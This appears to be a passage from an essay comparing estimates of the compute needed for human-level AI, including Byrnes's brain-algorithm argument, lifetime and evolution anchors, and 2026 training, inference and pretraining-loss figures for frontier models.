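Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's learning algorithms, thinks far less compute is needed. In a 2023 essay he argued that 10^14 FLOP per second, about what one gaming graphics card provides, would probably be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed, once someone had found the right algorithm and spent a few years improving it.

Byrnes expects a program that implements the brain's learning algorithm directly to need much less computation than a simulation of the brain's cells. He compares this to a pocket calculator, which takes millions of operations per sum to simulate at the level of its transistors, while a program that adds the numbers directly needs only one. Neurons are also slow and noisy, so the brain may use many of them where a chip needs a single number. Carlsmith found something similar in recordings from local networks of thousands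 of neurons, whose combined activity varied along only about ten dimensions.

Byrnes checks this against memory. He guesses that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores facts that a 2022 language model also contained. Such a model fits in a few hundred gigabytes, so the whole cortex might correspond to a few terabytes, instead of the 100 that one byte per synapse would suggest. Critics reply that the argument is circular. A 2022 language model did not match people's command of language, and spare capacity may be what lets a brain learn from so few examples.

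Byrnes thinks training should be compared to a single lifetime and that evolutionary history is irrelevant. The reason is much the same as Erdil's: the genome is more like a program's source code than its trained weights. A billion seconds at 10^14 FLOP per second is 10^23 FLOP, which would cost a developer a small fraction of the price of a current language model.

But nobody has found such an algorithm. Byrnes doesn't claim that current methods are this efficient, and he expects the gain to come from a different kind of AI. His argument is therefore little help in predicting when that AI will arrive, but it does suggest that a shortage of compute would not hold it back for long once it did.

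### Training compute in 2026

Developers seldom reveal how much compute they use, but in December 2026 Anthropic's Jared Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models, such as Claude Fable, could have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

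| Training estimate | FLOP |
|---|---|
| One lifetime at Byrnes's 10^14 per second | 10^23 |
| One lifetime, Erdil | 10^23 to 10^25 |
| Kimi K2.5, pretraining | about 10^25 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 |
| One lifetime, with Cotra's allowance for machines | about 10^27 |
| Cotra's formula, horizon of 1 second | 3 × 10^30 |
| All of evolution, Cotra | about 10^41 |

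Erdil estimates that training a model with 10^26 FLOP takes as much computation as the brains of 10 to 1,000 people do in their first 30 years. Such a model is also trained on far more text than a person could read in that time. The lifetime estimates have so far been a better guide to the compute required than the higher ones. They can't be called correct, because a person also learns to see, walk and cook with that computation, and these models have learned only part of what a person learns.

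Running the models also seems to take no more compute than a brain uses. Nesov guesses that recent Claude Opus models use about 450 billion parameters per token. At 50 tokens a second, several times a comfortable reading speed, such a model would need 4.5 × 10^13 FLOP per second, which is towards the low end of Carlsmith's range. Erdil had expected AI that automates remote work to need at least as much compute as the brains of the people it replaced. For well-defined tasks in software and mathematics, a single copy of a model appears to need less than a brain, though a developer may run many copies at once.

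Kaplan also published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which shows how well its models predict text before reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) lists the scores Kaplan presented alongside it, which come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
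| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predicted text almost equally well, but reinforcement learning made the later ones much more capable. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them and still scored lower than o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss. So a model's knowledge of the world, to the extent that loss measures it, does not determine how well the model can use that knowledge. Developers added much of that ability in a second stage of training. In the Claude models of 2026, both stages together usually took less than 10^26 FLOP.

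Kaplan attributes the low totals to better algorithms, but finding those algorithms also takes compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even at a high price of $10 per H100-hour, with the chips running at 40% of their peak, that would buy about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for 14 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Much of the spending goes to serving customers, but some pays for experiments on how to train the next model. If Erdil is right that evolution was a search for a good learner, these experiments are AI's closest equivalent to evolution, and the compute figure for a single training run doesn't include them.
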